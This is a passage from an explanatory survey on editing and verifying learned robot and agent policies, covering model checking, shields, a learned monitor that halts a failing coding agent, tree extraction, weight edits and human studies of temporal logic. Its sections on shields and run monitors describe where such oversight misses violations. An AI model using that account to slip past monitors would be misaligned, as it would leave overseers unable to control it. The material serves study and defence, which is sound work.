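The search covers at most 12 pairs (six table states, each with or without the banana). Without using a map, it finds a mistake that a few test runs could miss. With the correct edit, no such sequence exists, and the requirement holds on every map.

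Other questions require the map as well as the table, such as whether obstacles block the way to the banana. The table also can't show that the agent obeys a ban, because the agent can still enter a forbidden cell and accept the penalty. To check a ban, the program has to follow the actions the planner chose and look for any that lead to the trap. The 126-cell lunchbox grid has at most 1,512 combinations to search, so the operator could repeat the check whenever the map changes.

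The proof's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If the model assumes perfect detection, the program will find no violations, even if the real detector misses 2% of red lights. If an engineer measures that miss rate and adds it to the model, the program will calculate a 33% chance of at least one violation over 20 red lights. Checking the table also does not cover events that have no proposition, such as encountering a school bus.

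### Motion that follows the plan

A robot can also fail while moving between stages. Wang, Figueroa and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Logic Imitation*, studied a robot that scoops soup and carries it to another place. A motion policy learned from demonstrations can bring the spoon to its target even if someone pushes the arm. But if the soup spills on the way, the robot still carries the empty spoon to the target.

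Their method divides the task into modes, which are sets of situations with the same sensor readings. The four modes of the soup task are reaching for the soup, scooping, transporting and done. A person writes the permitted changes of mode in temporal logic, and software translates them into an automaton. When the sensors detect that the spoon is empty, the automaton sends the robot back to the soup. The lunchbox robot has no sensor that detects a dropped banana.

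Replanning alone is not enough. If the learned motion tips the spoon at the same point every time, the robot will spill, go back and spill again forever. Wang and colleagues show that a motion policy can carry out any sequence of modes that the automaton produces if it has two properties:

- invariance, which means that motion starting in a mode stays in it until it reaches the next one;
- reachability, which means that motion starting in a mode does eventually reach the next one.

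They get reachability from the type of policy. It is a dynamical system, a function that assigns a velocity to every position $x$. When they fit it to the demonstrations, they require that the quantity

$$(x-x^*)^{\top}P\,(x-x^*)$$

shrinks along every path. This quantity is a kind of squared distance to the target $x^*$, so every path ends at the target, wherever a push has moved the arm.

Invariance is harder because the robot isn't given the boundaries of a mode and has to find them by crossing them. Each time it leaves a mode too early, the method places a flat barrier at the last position inside the mode. As the arm approaches a barrier, the method multiplies the outward part of its velocity by $1-\Gamma(x)$, where $\Gamma$ rises to 1 at the barrier. An outward velocity of 10 cm per second drops to 1 cm per second where $\Gamma=0.9$ and to zero at the barrier, but the arm can still move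 sideways.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated task with a single mode, starting the motion further and further from the demonstrations.

| Success rate | No noise | Small noise | Large noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| cloned neural network | 88.9% | 72.4% | 58.6% |
| cloned neural network with barriers | 91.9% | 83.6% | 76.0% |
| dynamical system | 100% | 97.0% | 86.9% |
| dynamical system with barriers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

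The barriers kept the neural network inside the mode, but some of its paths then got stuck before reaching the target. The dynamical system needed only four barriers to succeed every time.

The proof covers disturbances of any size, both pushes within a mode and events that throw the robot out of one, such as a spill. There must be finitely many disturbances, and they can lead only to modes that occurred in the demonstrations. Each mode must also be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In 30 trials of the soup task on a real arm, six people disturbed the task, and the robot eventually succeeded every time. By the same calculation as before, 30 successes put the failure rate at no more than about 10%.

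The method guarantees only that the robot will eventually follow the rule, which limits its use for safety rules. A robot that spills soup can scoop again, because the formula permits going back. But a car can't safely learn where a junction begins by driving into it on red. The method also assumes perfect sensors, so it can correct errors in movement but not in detection.

If a new task uses the same modes, a person can edit the part of the formula that lists the permitted mode changes, and the robot can reuse the motions it has learned.

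### Blocking actions from outside

Instead of editing the policy, an engineer can add a shield, a separate program that checks each action before the robot carries it out. If an action would break a rule, the shield changes the action or replaces it with a safe one. As *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out, a shield works regardless of how engineers trained the main controller. It can therefore protect a neural network that has no readable rules. It can also block some bad actions whose cause an edit leaves in place, such as a reward that makes the trap attractive.

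But a shield doesn't change the policy's goal. Suppose an operator forbids the burger, which is nearer than the sandwich. With an edited table, the planner sends the robot to the sandwich. With a shield and the old table, the robot heads for the burger, the shield blocks the last step, and the robot may stay there.

This also happens with robot policies that are neural networks trained to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls it "shield collapse". When the policy and the shield keep disagreeing, the corrections can prevent the robot from finishing, especially on harder tasks. The paper proposes recording what the shield would have done and training the policy on these corrections. An operator with an editable table can change the plan without this retraining.

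The evidence that shields reduce violations is fairly good. *CarryOn* (2026) tested one on simulated tasks in which a robot has to avoid objects and people's hands. With the OpenVLA-OFT policy, violations fell to 17.2%, compared with 42.0% under an earlier safety layer. With another policy, VLAct, they fell from 44.8% to 26.1%. Another score, VF, rose only to 14.8% and 13.9%, respectively. VF appears to be the share of episodes that the robot completed without a violation. If so, the robot neither broke a rule nor finished its task in at least 60% of episodes.

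The result on a real robot was much better. *CarryOn*'s policy had learned to move a carrot with nothing in the way. When the experimenters added an obstacle, the robot completed none of 20 trials without contact, but with the shield it completed all 20. With so few trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

### Shields and detection errors

A shield that uses the same detector as the planner misses the same red lights, so the violation rate stays at 2%. A second detector helps if it fails in different situations. If it misses 5% of red lights independently of the first, both miss only 0.1%. Fog or glare could affect both detectors, though, which would make the rate higher.

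Robots with general-purpose policies face the same problem with objects. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a vision-language model names the hazard at the start of a run, and a detector finds it in the camera image. The shield then keeps both the links of the arm and the hand away from an ellipsoid around the hazard. If the model names the wrong object, the shield keeps the arm away from that object instead of the actual hazard.

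Some methods check whether the camera image can be trusted. *ActFovea* (2026) compares changes in the image with the robot's movements, which can reveal that the image is out of date. It raised the success rate by 9.8 percentage points when images arrived late and by 7.0 points when the robot's actions drifted.

Another approach is to have the perception network output a set of possible states instead of a single best guess, as in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025). Engineers calibrate the size of these sets on examples where they know the true state. The shield then restricts actions according to the whole set. A car that can't tell whether a light is red or green would stop, so it would also stop at some green lights. If the set includes "red" at 99.5% of red lights, at most 0.5% of them get past the shield, which still allows up to a 10% chance of missing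 at least one red light in 20.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) compares its own shields with a conformal shield on a simulated aircraft that has to stay on a taxiway. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. If it outputs two possible distances and three possible headings, the conformal shield allows only actions that are safe in all six combinations. The more uncertain the estimates are, the fewer actions remain, and there may be none.

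### Learning when to stop a run

A shield needs a rule about which actions to block. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use recordings of successful and failed runs to learn rules for stopping an agent. The agent is a language model that tries to fix software bugs. They recorded it on 300 tasks and used 180 of the runs for learning and 120 for testing.

The learner chose from 5,356 simple conditions and combined ten of them into seven rules. One rule applies when the last 50 steps include at least eight repeated actions that failed. A person can read these rules, but one match isn't enough to stop the run. Instead, the monitor accumulates evidence as if it were betting that the run will fail. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it at every step by

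$$\frac{e^{\lambda X_t}}{1-p+p\,e^{\lambda}}$$

where $X_t$ is 1 if any rule applies at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. With the learned values of $p=0.78$ and $\lambda\approx0.328$, a step where a rule applies multiplies the stake by 1.066, and any other step multiplies it by 0.768. The stake therefore grows only if rules apply on more than about 81% of steps. The monitor ends the run when the stake reaches 100, but never before step 50. If a rule applies at every step, this happens at step 73.

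In the test, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of 22 that would have succeeded. It saved 34% of the tokens, the units of text the model processes. Two of the stopped runs had identical evidence, because a rule applied at every step of both. In one, the agent kept trying an edit that couldn't work, while in the other it had already made a useful change and would have succeeded.

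Chen and colleagues prove bounds on how often the monitor stops a good run and how often it misses a bad one. The proof assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones, and that removing one training run would rarely change the monitor's behaviour much. The threshold of 100 corresponds to a 1% error, but the full bound is looser, partly because the learner could disregard 10% of the successful training runs. The monitor stopped 13.6% of the 22 successful runs, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

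This guarantee limits how often the monitor makes mistakes over many runs. An operator correcting a red-light rule wants a different guarantee, because this one can't prevent a single forbidden action, especially one before step 50. It also applies only to the rules that the algorithm selected, so an operator who read the seven rules and deleted one that seemed unreasonable would have to measure the rate of false stops again on new runs.

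## Other policies that can be edited: trees, programs and neural networks

An operator can correct policies in several forms besides automata. Researchers have also stored policies as decision trees, programs and state machines, and in 2026 some edited the weights of a robot's neural network directly. For each form, an operator needs to know where the rule is, how much other behavior a change affects, whether the agent has to train again, and how to check the result.

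| Form | Where the rule is | What one change affects | New training? | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| automaton with a planner | a table entry | every route past the event | no, only planning | model checking, test runs |
| decision tree or program | a test or a line | every situation that reaches it | no | a solver if the world has a known model, test runs |
| list of named features | the list itself | every decision that used the feature | yes | the list, test runs |
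| state machine with thresholds | a number in a condition | every condition that uses the number | no | a solver for single moments, test runs |
| behaviour tree | a branch | every branch with lower priority | no | test runs |
| neural network | nowhere in particular | hard to know in advance | no, for direct weight edits | test runs |
| code around an agent | a function | every step at which it runs | no | reading the code, test runs |

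The operator also needs to know whether the agent acts on the rule. Decision trees show that this depends less on the policy's form than on how engineers use it.

### Copying a neural network into a tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the ball left of the paddle?", that ends in an action. Trees are easy to follow but hard to train by trial and error. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) therefore trains a neural network first and then trains a tree to imitate it. The method, VIPER, is a version of DAgger in which the network supplies the actions to imitate in place of a human expert. It fits a new tree to the enlarged dataset after each round and keeps the best tree at the end.

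VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a mistake is costly. The weight of a situation $s$ is

$$V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the difference between the network's value for the situation and the value of the worst action. Suppose the three possible moves in the video game Pong are worth 10, 9.9 and 9.8 while the ball is far away, and 10, 2 and 1 when it is about to reach the paddle. The weights are 0.2 and 9, so the second situation turns up 45 times as often in the training sample. In Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, and DAgger without the weights needed 7,967.

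As with an automaton extracted from a network, editing the tree corrects the agent only if the tree replaces the network. Bastani and colleagues use the tree to control the agent, so the tree needs its own tests, because it can make mistakes that the network doesn't.

That happened in a toy version of Pong, where the paddle plays against a wall. The tree had 31 nodes and played 50 perfect games, which by the rule of thumb for clean tests only puts the failure rate below about 6%. Bastani and colleagues then used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, to look for any starting position in the upper half of the screen from which the ball would not come back up within 40 steps. If no such position exists, the paddle returns the ball every time and never loses. The solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge, and the paddle swings back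 and forth and may miss it. The original network did not fail in this case, though it may have failed in others that nobody could search for.

Bastani and colleagues corrected the tree by adding a test at the top that chooses a safer action in the faulty region. They ran the solver again, and it proved that the edited tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds. The proof assumes that there is no friction and that the ball always has some minimum vertical speed. They could not prove the same thing for Atari Pong because they had no model of the game's physics.

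### Trees as editable programs

A tree of 31 nodes fits on a page, but one of 769 nodes doesn't, and VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, made the trees smaller with INTERPRETER, a method that can test the difference between two features. To decide whether to move up in Pong, for example, a player compares the height of the ball with that of the paddle. INTERPRETER can do this in one test, while a tree that tests one feature at a time needs many tests and can only approximate the comparison. Including differences greatly increases the number of candidate tests. The game Seaquest has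 172 features and therefore 14,706 pairs. INTERPRETER first drops features that never change, which leaves 54 features and 1,431 pairs.

INTERPRETER then turns the tree into a Python program of nested if-else statements. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks they copied in six of eight Atari games, but failed to control two simulated walking robots. Kohler and colleagues also tested VIPER's weighting on the original Atari Pong, where trees of equal size performed about equally well with and without it.

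In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that is supposed to rescue divers. The learning agent earns points for killing enemies but none for each diver it saves, so both the network and its copy left the divers below. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the start of a 32-node program to make the submarine rise whenever the first diver's horizontal position is above zero. This raised the share of games with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5% without retraining.

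Because that line comes first, it overrides all the other tests whenever its condition holds, including any that would steer the submarine away from an enemy. The 98.5% figure measures only rescues, so it wouldn't show points lost elsewhere.

A readable line can also control more than it appears to. Kohler and colleagues used INTERPRETER to copy an expert's rule for fertilising maize in a simulator. The rule applies doses of 27, 35 and 54 units at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing, and the resulting program reproduced every dose. One of the program's tests is whether "nitrogen" minus the days since sowing is below −17.5. If "nitrogen" means the total applied so far, which fits the dates, this test sets the timing of both later doses, because 27 − 45 and 62 − 80 both equal −18. Raising the first dose to 30 would then delay the other two by three days. The expert's rule has no such link, so even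 someone who knows it well could be surprised by this effect.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

In Atari Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the two are almost always at the same height. An agent can play well by watching the paddle instead of the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that neural networks do this. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced a network's actions looked sensible, but when the researchers hid the opponent, the agent failed to catch the ball.

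They found the problem using agents called SCoBots, which decide in stages. The first stage lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position. The second computes relations between them, such as distance and speed, using functions that a person chose. The last stage uses only these named quantities to pick an action. Researchers call such a stage a concept bottleneck because all information has to pass through it. A small neural network learns the last stage by trial and error, and a decision tree then copies it.

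A user corrects a SCoBot by deleting the opponent's position from the last stage's inputs and retraining the agent. Kohler and colleagues corrected the same fault in their Pong program without retraining, by replacing the opponent's height with the ball's height in the one test, out of six, that used it. The edited program scored as well as before in the ordinary game, and its score no longer dropped in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

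Replacing the variable is quicker, but it worked partly because the two heights are 99.9% correlated in the ordinary game, so a threshold that suited one also suited the other. The same swap isn't possible in the earlier example of a car that brakes when a dashboard light is on, because a threshold for the light can't be applied to the distance to the car ahead. Deleting the feature works in both cases. It also covers every test at once, including any the operator would have overlooked, though retraining can change the rest of the policy too.

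A designer can also prevent the fault by choosing the features well. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues used only the movements of the ball and the player's own paddle as features, so their tree could not rely on the opponent. But few designers know in advance which feature will mislead an agent, and nobody had noticed this shortcut in Pong before.

### Repairing a robot's thresholds

In many robots, a state machine switches between small control programs. A soccer robot might have one program for going to the ball and another for kicking it. The switch depends on thresholds such as "closer than 80", and values that work on one carpet can fail on another. *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2018) lets a roboticist correct such thresholds without having to find them. The roboticist marks a moment in a recorded run when the robot was in the wrong state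 and names the state it should have been in.

In their example, the robot kept going to the ball when it should have kicked. Their program inserts the recorded measurements into the robot's code, which leaves four conditions for kicking.

| Measurement | Value at that moment | Must be | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiming error | π/60 | below π/50 | yes |
| distance to the ball | 50 | below 80 | yes |
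| sideways distance | 40 | below half of 80 | no |
| time since the last kick | 3 | above 2 | yes |

A solver then looks for the smallest set of changes that makes the robot kick. It raises the maximum distance from 80 to 80.5, which raises the sideways limit to 40.25.

The correction concerned a single moment, but the new number applies in every game. It also loosens the limit on total distance, which did not cause the error. The sideways limit also depends on a viewing angle, and widening that angle would have fixed the error without changing the limit on total distance. The solver could not make that repair because it cannot handle the sine of an unknown angle, so it treats the angle as fixed.

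When corrections contradict each other, the solver can ignore some of them for a penalty. In the example, ignoring the correction adds a penalty of 1, and changing a threshold adds a penalty equal to the size of the change. The solver therefore makes a repair of 0.5, but it would have left the robot as it was if the kick had required a change of 5. The total penalty also mixes units, so a change of half a unit of distance counts as much as a change of half a radian, or 29 degrees.

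Holtz and colleagues reported that a simple attacker repaired in this way outperformed a more complex, expert-tuned one that had won the lower bracket finals at the RoboCup 2017 robot soccer tournament. Holtz, Guha and Biswas (2020), in *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair*, extended the tests to autonomous driving and reported that a few corrections were enough and did not harm performance elsewhere. The method never adds a state or a transition, so it can't add behavior the designers left out. Gutierrez and colleagues' algorithm, by contrast, changes the structure of the automaton.

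### Adding a branch to a behaviour tree

Many roboticists now use behaviour trees instead of state machines. Unlike a decision tree, a behaviour tree has both actions and conditions as its leaves, and each leaf returns success, failure or "still running". The nodes above the leaves combine these results. A sequence node runs its children in order until one fails, and a fallback node runs them in order until one succeeds. The robot goes through the tree many times per second.

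Suppose a robot with ten states should recharge whenever its battery is low. In a plain state machine, the designer adds a recharging state and a transition to it from each of the ten, and then has to decide which state the robot enters afterwards. In a behaviour tree, the designer adds one branch near the top that checks the battery before anything else. When the battery is full, that branch no longer applies, and the robot continues with the first branch whose conditions hold.

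The robot can resume its task only if it can tell from its surroundings how far it got. A behaviour tree for the kitchen task needs a condition such as "the milk is already fetched", and if no sensor can detect this, the designer has to add a variable that remembers it. An automaton doesn't need the extra variable because its current state records the robot's progress. Designers can also reduce the ten transitions to one by grouping the states and attaching the transition to the group.

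*On the programming effort required to generate Behavior Trees* (2022), by Iovino and colleagues, compares the work of programming behavior trees and finite state machines, and *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (2024) compares the two again. In practice, programmers may use them in similar ways. *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (2022) examined open-source robot projects and found similar patterns in how developers structured their models and reused code in both.

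### Rules that a language model writes and repairs

In the methods above, people chose the edits or approved the corrections behind them. In *You Don't Need To Train*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose the edits. Their tool for Agentic Heuristic Learning builds software that recognises activities, such as walking or jogging, from the motion sensors in a phone or watch. They call this software a policy, but it only labels activities and doesn't control anything.

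The language model reads a description of the data and proposes a design from a fixed set of parts, such as tree rules, stored examples and smoothing over time. The tool tests the design and lists its mistakes, and the model then suggests a repair and explains why it should help. The finished software runs without the language model, and a person can edit the software's settings in a text file.

On the MotionSense data set, the first design had a macro F1 score of 0.9371 (an average over activities that combines missed and false detections, with 1 as the best score). Smoothing over time and a different choice of features raised it to 0.9528, but this gain can't be credited to either change alone. Deeper trees then raised the score to 0.9604, and the tool rejected a larger set of trees because it added almost nothing. Yuan and colleagues also report 0.9604 as their benchmark result, which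 suggests that the tool selected repairs on the same data used for the final evaluation, so the true gains may be smaller.

Yuan and colleagues also describe a manual edit. If the label keeps switching between walking and jogging, a user can increase the number of recent labels that vote on the output. They report no score for this edit, but its effect is predictable. With five votes instead of three, two wrong labels in a row no longer change the output, but when someone really starts to jog, the output changes after three new labels instead of two.

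Other parts of the same file are much harder to edit. For one data set, the tool chose 64 trees of depth 8, which can have up to 16,384 leaves in total. A person can open any leaf, but changing one would rarely alter the trees' majority vote.

### Changing a neural network's weights

Large robot models such as π0.5 follow written instructions but have no explicit rules to read or edit. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) tried to correct π0.5 by calculating new weights without training. They worked in simulation, on tasks the policy had never trained on.

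The robot was told to put the cube and then the banana in the bowl, but after picking up the cube, it usually let go before reaching the bowl. Abbas and Seraj replayed 21 of these early releases with the same images and different instructions. When they gave the cube a different name, the robot still let go every time. When they moved the words "in the bowl" next to the cube, it let go in only one to three cases. They concluded that the policy had applied "in the bowl" only to the banana.

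Their edit makes the network process the original instruction the way it processes the clearer one. For each edited layer, they record the internal activity under the original wording in a matrix $K$, and the change that the clearer wording makes to the layer's output in a matrix $V$. The change to the weights is

$$\Delta W=K^{\top}(KK^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}V$$

which makes $K\,\Delta W$ approximately equal to $V$, while the small number $\lambda$ keeps the change from becoming too large.

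A small example shows how such an edit affects other situations. Suppose the recorded activity is $(2,0)$, the desired change in output is 1, and we ignore $\lambda$. Then $\Delta W$ has the entries 0.5 and 0, and the recorded activity produces an extra output of 1, as intended. But the activity $(1,3)$ also produces an extra 0.5, because it overlaps with the recorded one. The output stays the same only for activities without overlap, such as $(0,3)$. In π0.5, the engineers can calculate the overlap for any situation they have recorded, but they can't list all the other situations in which overlap will change the output.

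The edit raised successes from 27 to 106 out of 128 new attempts. A random change of the same size made no difference. Giving the unedited robot the clearer instruction worked about as well as the edit, with 57 successes in 64 attempts compared with 50 for the edited robot. The edit is therefore mainly useful when nobody can change the instruction.

Abbas and Seraj then ran the edited policy on 15 other tasks. Successes out of 64 rose from 22 to 44 for picking up eyeglasses and from 8 to 36 for putting the cube to the left of the bowl. Putting it to the right of the bowl failed every time, as before. They had predicted none of these results. The side effects they could detect were beneficial, but an operator who can't predict beneficial side effects is no better able to predict harmful ones.

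### Fixed and broken attempts

Abbas and Seraj also gave seven copies of the language model Claude Opus one failing task each and asked them to write an edit. The copies could inspect the network and test up to two candidates, but they could not see one another's work. Four submitted the policy unchanged. An edit for the eyeglasses raised successes from 18 to 27 out of 64, and one for moving a mustard bottle raised them from 8 to 11 out of 64. Both gains could have been due to chance.

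The seventh, which had the cube and the banana, worked out that the wording was the problem. It changed 1,024 values that control the gripper so that they take effect only when the robot is about to let go too early. Success rose from 11 to 27 of 64 attempts. Compared with the unedited policy from the same starting positions, the edit turned 22 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures.

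Six of the 11 cases that had previously succeeded now failed, but some of these failures may be due to chance. The simulation is not exactly repeatable, and when Abbas and Seraj reran policies with unchanged weights, about a third of the outcomes flipped. To estimate the effect of chance alone, suppose each policy succeeded at its own fixed rate, wherever the objects started.

| Outcome | Observed | Expected if the start had no influence |
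|---|---|---|
| both succeed | 5 | 4.6 |
| only the edited policy succeeds | 22 | 22.4 |
| only the unedited policy succeeds | 6 | 6.4 |
| both fail | 31 | 30.6 |

The observed numbers are almost exactly what chance would produce, so they are no evidence that the edit destroyed a particular ability in the six cases or repaired particular starting positions in the 22. The edit made success more likely overall. An operator can predict that about four in ten attempts will succeed, but not which ones. Testing whether the edit harms a given start would require running that start many times with both sets of weights. With a transition table and a known map, the planner can compute the new route before the robot moves.

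An edit can also do what its author intended without helping. With more time, the copy that worked on stacking three cubes wrote an edit to stop the empty gripper from closing above the stack. In the 32 practice attempts, these mistakes fell from 73 to 5, but successes rose only from 16 to 17. The robot reached the third cube more often but then failed to place it. Abbas and Seraj conclude that engineers should edit the network's weights if it already does the right thing under some input, and train it otherwise.

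### Editing the code around an agent

A language model that shops online or queries a database runs inside ordinary software, often called a harness. The harness decides what the model sees, passes on its actions and returns the results. Engineers can therefore change an agent's behaviour by editing the harness, in code that a person can read. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-R1*, trained a second language model to write such edits. Training works as follows:

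1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks with the ordinary harness.
2. A program summarises the failures.
3. The editor reads the summary and writes a patch. The patch can act at the start of a task, before the agent decides, before its action takes effect, or after the result comes back.
4. The same agent repeats the whole batch with the patch installed.
5. The change in the average result becomes the editor's reward.

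The agent's weights never change. A patch that runs just before an action takes effect can rewrite or block that action, much like a shield.

| Share of tasks completed | Ordinary harness | With patches |
|---|---|---|
| online shopping | 31.2% | 42.2% |
| household tasks in a text world | 40.6% | 53.2% |
| database tasks | 61.0% | 65.3% |
| average | 44.3% | 53.6% |

The averages do not show that performance on some household tasks got worse. Scores rose from 16.9% to 58.4% on tasks that involve cleaning an object, but fell from 47.5% to 39.3% on tasks that involve two objects. This can happen because the reward is based on the average over a batch, so a patch that fixes five tasks and breaks two still increases the reward. An operator who cares about the two-object tasks would have to test them separately or change the reward.

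The editor had also seen failures from the same batches used to score these patches. Shao and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, in which the editor saw ten failures per benchmark and its patch had to work on 1,270 other tasks. Success still rose by 8.9 percentage points. Patches from two much larger language models without this training lowered it by 4.3 and 0.4 points. Their patches looked reasonable, but the models had no training signal from rerunning the agent to distinguish useful patches from the rest.

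## Whether people can read and correct learned rules

An edit repairs an agent only if the operator reads the rules correctly, notices the fault and makes the right change. Araki and colleagues made all their edits themselves, so their results show how well the planner carries out a correct edit, but not how often other people would make one. Other researchers have tested people on some of these steps, using temporal logic formulas and decision trees instead of transition tables.

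### Reading "until"

Linear temporal logic has only a few operators, but people who have studied it still misread them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022) gave short formulas to students in a university logic course and to researchers who already knew the logic. The most common reading error involved "until". Half of one class misread it in the same way, as did nine of the 11 students who later explained their reasoning aloud.

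In the formula $h\,U\,d$, $h$ means "the headlight is on" and $d$ means "the door is open". The formula requires the door to open at some point and the headlight to be on at every step before that. Some readers think the door never has to open (the "weak" reading). Others think the headlight must also go off when the door opens (the "exclusive" reading). *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents the exclusive reading next to the correct one when teaching the operator.

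| Run | Correct reading | Weak reading | Exclusive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| headlight on, then the door opens and the headlight goes off | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| headlight on, then the door opens and the headlight stays on forever | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| headlight on forever, door never opens | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |

The red-light rule from the driving domain, $\Box(r\Rightarrow(r\,U\,e))$, has the same problem. It requires every red light that the car reaches to turn green eventually. If a light is broken and stays red, a car that waits there forever breaks the rule, even though it never moves. To allow the endless wait, an operator has to replace $r\,U\,e$ with $(r\,U\,e)\lor\Box r$.

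Writing formulas was harder than reading them.

| Share of wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| from formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| from English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues describe a later survey that collected over 3,000 answers. It included 24 people from a research symposium on temporal logic and their colleagues. This group got about 20% of the reading questions and 34% of the writing questions wrong, though some members were short of time.

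One question asked for a formula meaning "red is on exactly once". Fourteen people across the survey wrote

$$\Diamond(\text{red}\land\bigcirc\Box\neg\text{red})$$

which means that at some point red is on and never comes on again. If red comes on at steps 1 and 3 and then stays off, the formula is true, because step 3 meets the description. A correct version also excludes red beforehand: $\neg\text{red}\;U\,(\text{red}\land\bigcirc\Box\neg\text{red})$.

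The people in these surveys didn't have the tools that engineers use to check formulas, which might have caught some of their errors. Reading a transition table is also different from reading a formula, because the reader looks up one state and one event at a time and doesn't need to know what "until" means, but has to work out what each state stands for. Neither survey tested whether people can do this. Difficulty writing formulas affects operators whether they work with formulas or tables, because model checking an edited table still requires someone to state the requirement formally.

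### Noticing that a rule is unsafe

An operator who understands each symbol can still miss that a rule permits something dangerous. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The task was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to avoid the red players, who never moved, reach a flag and bring it home. Each person saw 30 starting positions, each with a rule for the blue team, and had to choose one of three answers:

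- every plan that follows the rule wins;
- no plan can follow the rule;
- some plans follow the rule and lose.

The rules were in signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic that can also express measured quantities and time limits. On average, people answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rules guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered that a rule guaranteed a win would have scored about 50%.

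More often than not, people judged a rule to be safe, both when it was safe and when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Suppose a rule requires the team to reach the flag and avoid the red players but leaves out bringing the flag home. It's easy to imagine a team that follows this rule and wins. To find the fault, the reader has to think of a team that picks up the flag and stays where it is. The tendency to accept rules as safe matters most for people whose job is to find faults.

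People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Siu and colleagues also showed some of the rules as indented English text and others as decision trees. Many people preferred the English, but neither format made a significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem.

The rules that Siu and colleagues tested had between 17 and 49 symbols, while the milk-and-cereal formula has nine, not counting brackets. Short rules may be easier to judge, although length had no significant effect within the tested range. Their participants also judged rules for a game they had just learned, whereas an operator may know the robot well.

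In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve accuracy with active learning, a teaching method in which people work with the material instead of only reading it. The average rose to 65%, but scores did not differ significantly between the groups that had no active learning, active learning, and active learning with feedback, so the rise isn't evidence that the method works.

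Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, and found 25. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

### Changing a teammate's decision tree

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let people make changes themselves. Their 50 participants each played Overcooked with an AI partner. In the game, two cooks make and serve as many soups as possible. Each person played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one kitchen, a barrier forced the cooks to pass ingredients to each other. In the other, they could work alone but earned more for soups with mixed ingredients, which rewarded sharing.

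There were five groups of ten people:

- one could edit the AI's decision tree between rounds;
- one saw the tree after the AI had spent five minutes adapting it to the person's play;
- one saw a fixed tree;
- one played with the same fixed tree but never saw it;
- one played with a fixed neural network.

The trees started with two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other. Editors could expand them to 16 leaves, choose what each test checked, and change the actions or their probabilities. They had no time limit. Paleja and colleagues compared each person's best score.

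| Comparison | Kitchen with barrier | Open kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| editable tree against visible fixed tree | no significant difference | editable tree better |
| visible against hidden fixed tree | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| neural network against editable tree | network better | no significant difference |

The first comparison is the fairest test of editing, because both groups started with the same tree and could read it. Editing helped in one of the two kitchens. Reading the tree without being able to change it did not help in either.

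The neural network started out ahead of the tree, scoring about 295 in the open kitchen in training with a simulated partner, compared with 171 for the tree. Editing may have closed part of this gap. But two programs following a simple hand-written plan for sharing ingredients scored 408 in the same kitchen, and none of the groups came near that.

In the open kitchen, people who knew decision trees well improved more from round to round than others did. Ratings of the editing interface averaged 58 with a standard deviation of 28, so opinions varied widely. In the kitchen with the barrier, the editors' scores fell after the first round and then recovered. Paleja and colleagues compare this to the early friction in a new human team. The drop could also mean that the first edits made the AI worse.

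These edits changed the AI's strategy. The AI had learned by trial and error, nobody had planted a fault in its tree, and the edits were judged by score. An editor succeeded by raising the score, even if the resulting tree was strange. Correcting a red-light rule is different because the operator has to find one particular error.

### Instructions that give the policy its structure

With InterPReT, the user never touches the policy's internal form. Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026), in *InterPReT*, let people teach an agent with demonstrations and ordinary sentences, such as "slow down before turns". The method works in a loop:

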